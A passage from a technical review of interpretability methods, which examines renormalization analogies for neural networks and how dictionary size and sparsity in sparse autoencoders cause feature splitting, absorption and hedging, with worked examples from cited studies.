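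A poor choice of coarse-graining can cause trouble even in the Ising model. Removing every other spin works well on a chain, where each removed spin has two neighbors. On a square grid, each removed spin has four neighbors, and removing it creates direct interactions among all of them. After more rounds, the description is still exact, but it contains interactions between distant spins. A physicist can delete these by hand, but the description then no longer preserves the observables exactly. Greenspan and colleagues warn that coarse-graining a network with the wrong notion of distance could produce similarly cryptic descriptions. They also don't know what should replace the rescaling step, since the numbers in a network have no units of length to change.

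The idea that deep learning performs renormalization has already needed qualification once. Mehta and Schwab studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which have visible units for the data and hidden units connected to them. Training adjusts the connections until the machine generates patterns on its visible units that resemble the data. Mehta and Schwab treated the hidden units as block spins and derived what they called an exact mapping between these machines and a form of renormalization devised by the physicist Leo Kadanoff.

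*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) showed that the equations behind this mapping are too weak to establish it. The equations also hold when the joint probability of a hidden pattern and a visible pattern is the product of their separate probabilities. In that case the hidden units are independent of the visible units and cannot summarize them, so no coarse-graining has taken place.

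De Mello Koch and colleagues also trained a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on 1.2 million simulated states of the Ising model at 60 temperatures. They passed patterns back and forth between the two layers and measured how quickly correlations in the results faded with distance. Near the temperature at which the magnet starts to magnetize, the predicted exponent for the spins is 0.125, and the machine's patterns came close to it. For a quantity that combines each spin with its four neighbors, and so reflects shorter distances, the predicted exponent is 1. Simulated Ising states on a grid of the same size gave 1.02, but the estimates from the machine's patterns did not converge. So the machine had reproduced the magnet's large-scale structure but not its finer structure. They did find correlations between hidden and visible units that resembled those of block spins, and they consider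 the connection worth pursuing.

Lin and colleagues object instead that Mehta and Schwab's machines learn from unlabeled data, while in renormalization someone decides in advance which large-scale properties to preserve. Greenspan and colleagues accept that such machines do not always recover the large-scale features physicists look for without further assumptions. They add that modern AI rarely uses these machines because they are hard to scale up, so results about them are little evidence about language models either way.

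Even the direction of the flow is unclear. An early outline of the research program described learning as a flow from a coarse description of the data to a finer one. Ari Brill, who later became one of the paper's authors, asked whether it should run the other way. He argued that a network that turns an image into a label discards detail, and that this allows it to generalize to new images. The direction seems to depend on the process. More training data lets a model distinguish more possibilities, which Greenspan and colleagues describe as roughly the inverse of renormalization, whereas a trained classifier discards detail as an image passes through its layers. If so, the implicit cutoff could differ between layers of the same network, and a dictionary size that suits an early layer could be too fine for a later one.

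## Measuring the scales of a trained network

Greenspan and colleagues expect researchers to find a network's natural scales mostly by experiment. Several existing measures could be a starting point. One ranks patterns across inputs, another ranks weights, and others record how a network responds to disturbances or noise. These measures may not agree, and many of the experiments used small networks.

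### Kernel spectra

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. Gaussian-process regression uses a kernel to estimate an unknown function from noisy examples, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. Training an extremely wide neural network can amount to the same calculation.

Mathematically, a kernel consists of modes. Each mode is a pattern across the inputs, and its eigenvalue λ determines how readily the regression learns it. With N examples and noise of variance σ², the regression learns, on average, a fraction

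λ / (λ + σ²/N)

of the mode's true strength. With a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives these values for three modes:

| Eigenvalue | Fraction learned from 100 examples | Fraction learned from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The regression learns half of a mode whose eigenvalue equals σ²/N. This threshold can serve as a cutoff, and more data lowers it.

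*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into a renormalization scheme. The scheme removes the modes with the smallest eigenvalues first and adds those eigenvalues to the noise variance, since a pattern that the regression can't learn acts like extra noise on everything else. For example, removing 1,000 modes with eigenvalues of 0.00001 raises the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.11. The removal stops at the first mode that the regression can learn, so the amount of data sets the cutoff. If the data contain no noise and the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, a rough calculation suggests that the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to the number of examples.

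Increasing the noise is enough to account for a removed mode when the modes are statistically independent. Otherwise, removing a mode also changes how much weight the regression gives to different inputs. Howard and colleagues tested this correction on a toy problem with one input variable and 100 examples. The standard theory predicts that the average estimate will be flat, while theirs predicts a slope of at most 0.03, and their simulations showed a slight slope. The toy problem is much simpler than a language model. Their theory also assumes a fixed kernel, while the kernel of a real network can change as the network learns features.

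Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, avoided that assumption by computing a kernel from networks after training. For a network with a single output f, this kernel, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is

K(x₁, x₂) = Σ (∂f(x₁)/∂w)(∂f(x₂)/∂w),

where the sum runs over all the weights w. Two inputs score highly if the same small changes to the weights would shift the network's output in the same direction for both. Each mode assigns a number to every input, which makes it a candidate for a feature. No theory guarantees that the leading modes of an ordinary trained network match its features, and Lin presents the idea as a conjecture to test.

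The clearest test used a network with 512 hidden neurons that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Researchers already know that this network represents a and b as sine and cosine waves of various frequencies and combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Lin found that the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 modes and again after the next 56. Each block of 56 was the right size for two families of waves. The first block's overlap with the waves in a was 27.5 out of a possible 28, and the second block's overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8.

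However, the first block already matched the waves in a and b before training, because of how Lin encoded the inputs and the symmetry of the task. A sharp drop in the spectrum therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything, and researchers need to compare the spectrum with that of the untrained network. The second block is better evidence of learning, because its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and grew as the network learned to generalize.

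The method also worked on a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, but only when applied to one layer or weight matrix at a time. The eigenvalues from different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so the largest ones would have dominated a combined spectrum.

Lin then tried a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, on 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories. Storing all the derivatives for 1,000 inputs and 100 possible outputs would take about 40,000 gigabytes even for a model with 100 million parameters, so Lin used an algorithm that finds the leading modes without storing the derivatives. Lin took 25 modes from each of the 18 layers and looked for the best match to each of 14 grammatical features of the predicted next word. For 13 of the features, the best mode did better than the best direction from principal component analysis. For instance, the best mode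 for plurals ranked an example with a plural predicted word above one without 80% of the time, compared with 72% for principal component analysis.

These results are correlational, since Lin did not alter the modes to see whether the model's output changed. They also provide little information about the model's implicit cutoff, because Lin chose to keep 25 modes per layer.

### Fisher information

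Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to its weights. Changing a weight with Fisher information I by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of about ½Iδ². With the other weights held fixed, N examples determine the weight to within about 1/√(NI). A hundred examples determine a weight with a Fisher information of 4 to within about 0.05, but a weight with a Fisher information of 0.0004 only to within about 5. If the second weight has a trained value of 0.5, a hundred examples aren't enough to distinguish it from zero.

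*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) uses this uncertainty to define a scale. The range of plausible weights narrows as a model receives more data. Removing data widens it again, and the weights with low Fisher information are the first to become indistinguishable from zero. The simplest version of the scheme deletes every weight whose Fisher information is below a cutoff.

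The paper tested this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers, pruning only the encoder's 15,680 weights. There was a large gap in the Fisher values near 0.1. Pruning below that cutoff hardly affected the loss, and the autoencoder still worked well with more than half of the weights gone. Soon after the gap, though, the loss became higher than it would have been from deleting the weights closest to zero. The paper interprets this as success, arguing that the scheme had already removed the unimportant weights and had only important ones left.

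Later experiments suggest that the ranking was also at fault. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning methods on two kinds of network and two sets of images. The networks had 55,000 to 540,000 parameters. In three of the four combinations, pruning by Fisher information alone did worse than pruning by weight size, and the difference was especially large for a vision transformer.

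Deleting a weight moves it to zero, but Fisher information does not measure how far that is. The 2026 paper therefore multiplies the weight's absolute value by the square root of its Fisher information, giving a distance of about √I |w|. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a Fisher information of 100, and another is 2 with a Fisher information of 1. The first weight ranks as more important by Fisher information, but its distance from zero is only 0.01, compared with 2 for the second. Pruning by distance did better than either of the simpler methods in all four combinations.

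Both papers score each weight separately, which can miss combined changes to the weights that don't affect the output. If a network's output depends only on w₁ + w₂, each weight has high Fisher information, yet raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The full Fisher matrix would show this, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, about 290 billion for a network with 540,000 parameters. A ranking of weights also doesn't show which features in activation space depend on them.

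### Stable regions

Researchers can also disturb a network's activations and measure how the output changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's residual-stream activations after the first layer to another's and measured the effect on the output. They found stable regions, also called activation plateaus, within which small movements hardly affect the output. The output changes quickly when the activations cross a boundary between regions. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions and led to different next-token predictions.

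Randomly initialized models had no such regions. In trained models, including OLMo-7B, the boundaries became sharper with more training and were sharper in larger models. Models therefore seem to learn these regions.

A model treats activations within one stable region nearly alike, so if a tool's parts separate them, the distinction makes little difference to the next token. Stable regions are much larger than the polytopes that some earlier work used as units. A polytope is a region where each of the network's gates stays either on or off. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary between stable regions but switched hundreds or thousands of gates. A gate-by-gate description of the model would therefore contain far more detail than its output reflects.

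The method is limited because activations halfway between two prompts may never occur on real text. A path between two prompts also measures a region in only one direction, and the region could be much narrower in another. A difference that leaves the next token unchanged may still affect later tokens, because attention can carry information forward.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in response to a small external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted this idea to language models. They replaced the field with a small change in the mix of data and measured how individual components of the model responded.

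Researchers can estimate these responses without retraining the model for each change. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and, for each set, record the average loss L and the loss ℓ on one token in its context. The token's susceptibility is minus the covariance between L and ℓ − L. Suppose three samples raise L by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 above its trained value, and ℓ exceeds L by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is about −0.007. If the token's loss changed by the same amount as the average loss in every sample, its susceptibility would be zero. Measuring the responses of several components gives each token a list of numbers, and tokens with similar lists presumably depend on the network in similar ways.

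*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 780,000 such lists from Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The lists formed clusters for patterns such as sentence starts, sentence ends, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. The paper identifies hundreds of patterns and finds that the structure persists in models of other sizes.

These clusters could show which tokens a model treats alike, but the researcher still has to set another explicit cutoff for how similar two lists must be to share a cluster. Greenspan and colleagues also point out that a component with a low susceptibility is irrelevant only to the changes in the data that the researcher considered.

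### Noise levels in diffusion models

In diffusion models, researchers can adjust the scale by changing the amount of noise. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to an image up to a chosen time, had the model remove it, and compared the result with the original. Past a critical time, the probability of recovering an image of the same class, such as the same kind of animal, suddenly dropped.

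They predicted this drop from the random hierarchy model, a recipe for artificial data with several levels. A class symbol produces a few lower-level symbols, each of those produces a few more, and so on down to the visible data. Suppose there are three steps, and each symbol has two possible rules for producing a pair of symbols. An example then has eight visible symbols and takes seven choices of rule (one at the top, two below it and four below those), so each class has 2⁷ = 128 versions. Different symbols never produce the same pair, so someone who sees all eight visible symbols can work back to the class. Noise makes the lowest symbols uncertain, and the uncertainty carries upward. In a deep hierarchy, this produces a noise threshold beyond which the class can't be recovered.

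Experiments on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, supported the prediction. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the transition at about 60–70% of the total diffusion time, based on 128 runs from each of 344 starting images. Near the transition, changes in one part of an image were correlated with changes across the whole image. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier theories of transitions in diffusion models did not consider hierarchical data and so did not include this growing range of correlation. The correlations are therefore better evidence of a hierarchy than the sudden loss of the class alone.

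By contrast, the model's ability to recover lower-level features declines gradually, so an image that has changed class can still contain elements of the original. Noise therefore doesn't erase one level completely before it affects the next.

The critical time measures a network's own scales only indirectly. It depends on the images and on how the developers add noise, so two different networks that had both learned the images well would probably have similar critical times. It also doesn't show which internal parts of a network represent the class. Most language models don't generate text by removing noise, though researchers have applied the same theory to diffusion models for text.

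The random hierarchy model is also useful for ordinary language models. Greenspan and colleagues describe work by Cagnetta and Wyart, who used it to study next-token prediction and found that a limited training set restricts the distance over which a model can detect correlations between tokens. Distant tokens in this data are related only through high-level symbols, so a model trained on too little data would miss coarse structure, whereas the implicit cutoff describes a limit on fine detail. Both limits may be needed to describe what a network has learned.

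### Small values that matter

A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices. Both the largest and the smallest values departed from the random pattern, and removing the smallest made the models' predictions worse. This is evidence against ranking a network's directions by size and treating the small ones as noise.

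A small singular value can matter if the inputs in its direction are large. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.1, but typical inputs have a size of 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The outputs then have sizes of 0.1 and 1, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes more.

This result is about weights, so it doesn't directly show that low-variance directions in activation space matter, although the earlier two-coordinate example shows that they can.

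Kernel eigenvalues can also mislead because they depend on how common a feature is. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and adds s² to the kernel for any two inputs that share it, its eigenvalue in isolation is ps². A feature present in half of all inputs therefore has an eigenvalue 5,000 times as large as that of an equally strong feature present in one input in 10,000. Fisher information is also an average over inputs, so it can undervalue weights that matter only in rare cases. Before discarding a small component, a researcher has to remove it and check whether the observable changes, including on the rare inputs where it is active.

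### Comparing the measures with a dictionary

To find out whether an SAE is too detailed, researchers would need to compare these measures with dictionaries of different sizes. Greenspan and colleagues listed the relationship between kernel modes and SAE latents as an open question in early 2026. Lin did not compare the two, because the roughly 65,000 tokens in the Gemma experiment were probably too few to train an SAE. Researchers could instead use an SAE trained on more text.

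Latents are fairly simple to compare with kernel modes, because both assign a number to every input. Suppose a trained model's eigenvalues drop sharply after 200 modes, and the untrained model's do not. A researcher could train dictionaries of increasing size on the same layer and find the size at which the latents can reproduce those 200 modes. If the latents added by larger dictionaries had no effect on the chosen observable, that would suggest the extra detail came from the tool.

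A researcher could use stable regions to test individual splits. For example, a larger dictionary might divide a latent for scientists into latents for Einstein and Turing. The researcher could then replace the Einstein direction in an activation with the same amount of the Turing direction. If the observables barely change across many prompts, the model probably doesn't use the distinction at that layer. Equally large changes in random directions would show how much effect to expect by chance. Using Fisher information would take more work, because the researcher would first have to determine which weights produce or use each latent.

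It would also help to test the measures on a network whose scales are already known. Greenspan and colleagues recommend artificial data with a known hierarchy for this. With the random hierarchy model, a researcher could train networks on different amounts of data, so that some learn only part of the hierarchy. The researcher could then confirm which levels each network can use and see which measures detect the difference. A measure that failed this test would be a poor basis for choosing the size of a language model's dictionary.

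## How dictionary size and sparsity set the level of detail

Researchers set an SAE's explicit cutoff through its dictionary size and sparsity. As Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the usual advice is to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each one. One might hope that the reconstruction error would stop falling once the dictionary had room for all of the model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, five of which appear here:

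| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The first doubling of the dictionary cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. The reductions shrank gradually in between, so these results don't show a natural size at which to stop.

### Feature splitting

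The sparsity penalty explains why the latent for scientists disappears from a larger dictionary instead of remaining alongside the latents for Einstein, Turing and others. Suppose the model represents Einstein as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, a direction that all scientists share and another that only Einstein has. A small dictionary with just a scientist latent misses Einstein's own direction, which gives a squared error of 1. A larger dictionary could add a latent for that direction, and the two latents would reconstruct the activation exactly at a penalty of 2λ. But a single latent pointing along the sum would also reconstruct it exactly, at a penalty of only about 1.41λ, because the sum has a length of √2. Once every frequently mentioned scientist has a latent of this kind, the general latent does little to reduce the loss.

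The shared direction is a component of every specific latent, but no latent represents it alone. This matters if a later layer reads only the shared direction, perhaps to predict words such as "theory", because a researcher will then see many connections from the latents for individual scientists where the model has one. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a forum post about simplifying the connections between latents, reports cases in which splitting kept SAEs from finding the direction that mattered to the computation.

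Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider splitting less of a problem. One SAE they examined had separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and "l". Both were easy to identify, and a researcher might want one latent or two, depending on the task. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier for each letter on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects misses and false alarms. This method can show that two latents belong to the same human category, but not whether the model processes their tokens the same way.

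Greenspan and colleagues compare splitting to cases in physics where things that look identical at a coarse resolution separate at a finer one. The comparison works only if the model has the finer distinction. Splitting can also have causes unrelated to resolution, such as a feature that occupies several dimensions.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a parent feature is active on 10% of tokens and a child feature on 2%, always together with the parent. Both features have a strength of one, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary can give each feature its own latent, or use one latent for the parent alone and another for the parent and child combined.

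| Features present | Share of tokens | Total activity with separate latents | Total activity with a combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent only | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| parent and child | 2% | 2 | 1.41 |
| average over all tokens | | 0.12 | 0.108 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is about 10% lower with the combined latent. The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.12 to 0.10. Training SAEs that limit this number directly therefore also encourages absorption, because it frees a latent for something else. However, absorption leaves the parent latent off whenever the child is present.

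Training can reach this solution gradually. In a proof by Chanin and colleagues, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the parent's direction has moved into the child's latent. When both features are present, the parent latent has activity 1 − δ and the child latent has activity 1, so the total falls steadily from 2 to 1. The proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer than one. If the direction has to keep length one, the total is

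1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which still falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. Every small step toward absorption lowers the loss.

They also tested this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features fired only when the common one did, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rare feature's latent but still recovered the other two. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the rare feature fired without the common one 5% of the time.

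The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't activate on the word "short", although the model could spell that word, but a latent specific to "short" did. The "short" latent's direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction (cosine 0.12), but it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did, so it contributed about as much. Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once they removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

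This experiment is good evidence that the dictionary distorted the model's scales. Although people chose the category "starts with S", the ablation showed that the model used the corresponding direction to spell "short". The dictionary separated "short" from other words that start with S, even though the model relied on the same direction for all of them. A researcher who used such a latent to monitor for deception could miss cases in the same way, and could not discover this by examining the inputs that activate the latent.

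Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if all the general latents are completely off and one specific latent has a much larger effect than any other. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

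### Dictionaries that are too small or too sparse

A tool can be coarser than the model and still be correct, but shrinking an SAE's dictionary to avoid absorption does more than remove detail. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than the data has features mixes correlated features together, and that this mixing, which they call feature hedging, gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. The reconstruction error causes it, not the sparsity penalty.

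Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent to represent the parent and child from the table, and there is no penalty. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on 2% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.02. Tilting it 13 degrees toward the child reduces the average to about 0.015, because the improvement on tokens that contain both features outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction of the parent alone. A small dictionary therefore tilts the general latent, whereas a large one can stop it from firing on some tokens where its feature is present. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso think that language models almost certainly have more features than the dictionary has latents, and that those features are correlated, so hedging is hard to avoid.

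The wrong sparsity has a similar effect. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an average of 11 features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, because each active latent had to help reconstruct several features. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing. Each latent gained a small positive component of the features that tended to occur with its own, and a negative component of those that tended not to. Lowering L0 can therefore make latents look cleaner without bringing them closer to the model's features.

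Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's layer, and there may not be a single one. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first 13 layers and 50–100 in the rest. They warn against treating these ranges as optimal, since the results varied from letter to letter. If different features are best captured at different levels of sparsity, any L0 for the whole dictionary is a compromise.

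*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, instead of the sparsest one. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536. Suppose an activation needs 40 latents from the smaller dictionary but only 36 from the larger. Ignoring the bits for the latents' strengths and the error, the description takes 560 bits with the smaller dictionary and 576 with the larger, even though the larger one uses fewer latents. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, this criterion favored latents for line segments over latents for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments. It usefully penalizes needless splitting, but like the usual SAE loss, it doesn't take later layers into account.

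### The search for a final list

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's "true features". Leask and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units don't break down into smaller ones.

To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already there, so they used it to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they first sorted the latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close match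 among the 768 in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise for the larger SAE.

Dictionary size therefore changes how much of the model's activity an SAE covers as well as how finely the SAE divides it. This supports Greenspan and colleagues' view that size is a setting, not a scale in its own right. Researchers who double the dictionary size cannot assume the new latents are only finer versions of the old ones.

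Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggested that the larger SAEs' latents were combinations of the smaller SAEs' latents. For example, if a network represents three colors and three shapes independently, a dictionary could have six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down the latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

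Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A meta-SAE is also itself an SAE, so someone has to choose its dictionary size and sparsity. Its training encourages the same splitting and combining, so its parts may be no more fundamental than the latents it breaks down.

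Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a canonical list, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Their evidence supports this for the SAEs they studied, which came from two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist. GPT-2 might use a feature for Einstein in one computation and the separate properties in another, and decomposing the Einstein latent's direction does not show which computations use the Einstein feature and which use the properties.

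### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the SAE training objective itself rules out hierarchies, so a better training algorithm would not avoid absorption. The paper assumes the usual SAE loss but an ideal encoder, which always finds the best strengths for the latents, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary has to meet.

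One condition on an optimal dictionary restricts the angle θ between two latents' directions. The second latent's activity is first rescaled so that its average is zero and its lowest value is −1. The condition requires −cos θ to lie within the range that this rescaled activity covers while the first latent is off. If the two latents are independent and rarely active, the range runs from −1 to above 1, so any angle is allowed. But if the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors, the labrador latent is off whenever the dog latent is off, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. Then cos θ must equal 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent for all dogs and a separate one for labradors.

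Splitting satisfies the condition by replacing the dog latent with a latent for each breed, and absorption does so by narrowing the dog latent to every dog except labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations. Dorrell did find violations when applying the same SAE to French and German text and to computer code, so the test can detect them. If an ordinary SAE has no parent and child latents, that isn't evidence that the model lacks hierarchies, because the SAE's training objective would remove those latents even if the model had hierarchies.

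The objective also has no built-in point at which splitting stops. If two latents reconstruct an activation, replacing them with a single latent that points along the sum of their contributions never increases the sparsity penalty, and reduces it whenever the two directions differ. With enough latents, the best dictionary can give each data point its own. It can use fewer only when several data points lie in the same direction from the offset b, or so close to b that they need no latent. With the SAE loss in its usual form, adding a latent lowers the loss as long as some activation is further than λ/2 from its reconstruction. In this idealized setting, λ sets the explicit cutoff as a distance in activation space, regardless of the model's later computation.

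A probabilistic reading of the loss leads to a similar conclusion. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows that minimizing the squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable latent activities under certain assumptions. One is that activities at different positions in the same input, such as neighboring image patches, are independent. Summing the penalty over latents also amounts to assuming that the latents are independent. A child that never fires without its parent violates that assumption.

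Trained SAEs do not necessarily reach the optimum that such theories describe. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, followed a published protocol meant to map when SAEs recover or merge features. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, a varying share of which formed parent–child pairs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with different random starts on ten combinations of settings. None of them recovered the full set of features or merged a pair.

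The SAEs instead reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched nothing. For the typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5–0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match. The SAEs also used 10 to 28 times the correct share of latents. Doubling the training time for one combination of settings made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method over the full range of settings, also produced no recoveries or merges.

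These results show that an SAE can reconstruct its input with low error while finding almost none of the features, and that a theory of optimal dictionaries may not describe the ones that training produces. They do not show that SAEs for language models are in the same state, because the SAEs trained here were far denser, with roughly a quarter to a half of their latents active. The data were also much harder than the four perpendicular features on which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated absorption, since about eight features were active at once in a crowded space.

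### Matryoshka dictionaries

If one dictionary size cannot serve for both general and specific features, a researcher can train several sizes together. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues minimize

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over a list of sizes. (They add a small term to keep latents from going permanently inactive.) In their main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

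The parent and child example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent latent belongs to the inner dictionary and the child latent only to the full one. If the parent latent has a hole, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on the 2% of tokens with both features, and its squared error there is 2. Without the hole, it misses only the child feature, and the error is 1. The hole therefore adds 0.02 to the average error. It reduces an L1 penalty on the full set of latents by only about 0.012λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

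On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was large. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones that also kept an average of 40 latents active:

| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| variance explained | 70% | 72% |

At higher values of L0, the model also predicted text about equally well with either SAE's reconstructions. In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE kept a general latent for female words while also learning latents for the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent did not activate on either name.

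Most of this evidence compares the hierarchy with human categories, such as first letters, professions, sentiment and programming languages. The model's predictions provide an independent check on the whole reconstruction, but not on which latents are parents of which. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know exactly which facts about the board matter, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model is small, but it still suggests that an advantage on word categories may not carry over to other kinds of structure.

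The researcher chooses the levels of a Matryoshka SAE, so the method replaces one explicit cutoff with several. Using three levels instead of five preserved the model's predictions better but increased absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but preserved predictions less well. The inner dictionaries are also narrow, so hedging should tilt their latents, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso have proposed a modified Matryoshka SAE to address this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee the same important latents at different levels of sparsity, or even in different training runs.

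### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one pass. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction best matches the remainder.
3. Add that latent to the reconstruction and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
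4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, the ordinary encoder found only latent 1 in the mixture x = (1.5, 0.866) and left a squared error of 0.75. Matching pursuit also starts with 1.5 units of latent 1, which leaves (0, 0.866), but it then finds latent 2 at a strength of 0.75, and the squared error drops to about 0.19. With further steps, the strengths approach the correct values of 2 and 1. But if the dictionary also contains d₄, the direction along the mixture, matching pursuit picks d₄ first and stops. Matching pursuit computes more accurate strengths for a given dictionary than the ordinary encoder does, but it cannot show whether the dictionary has the right entries.

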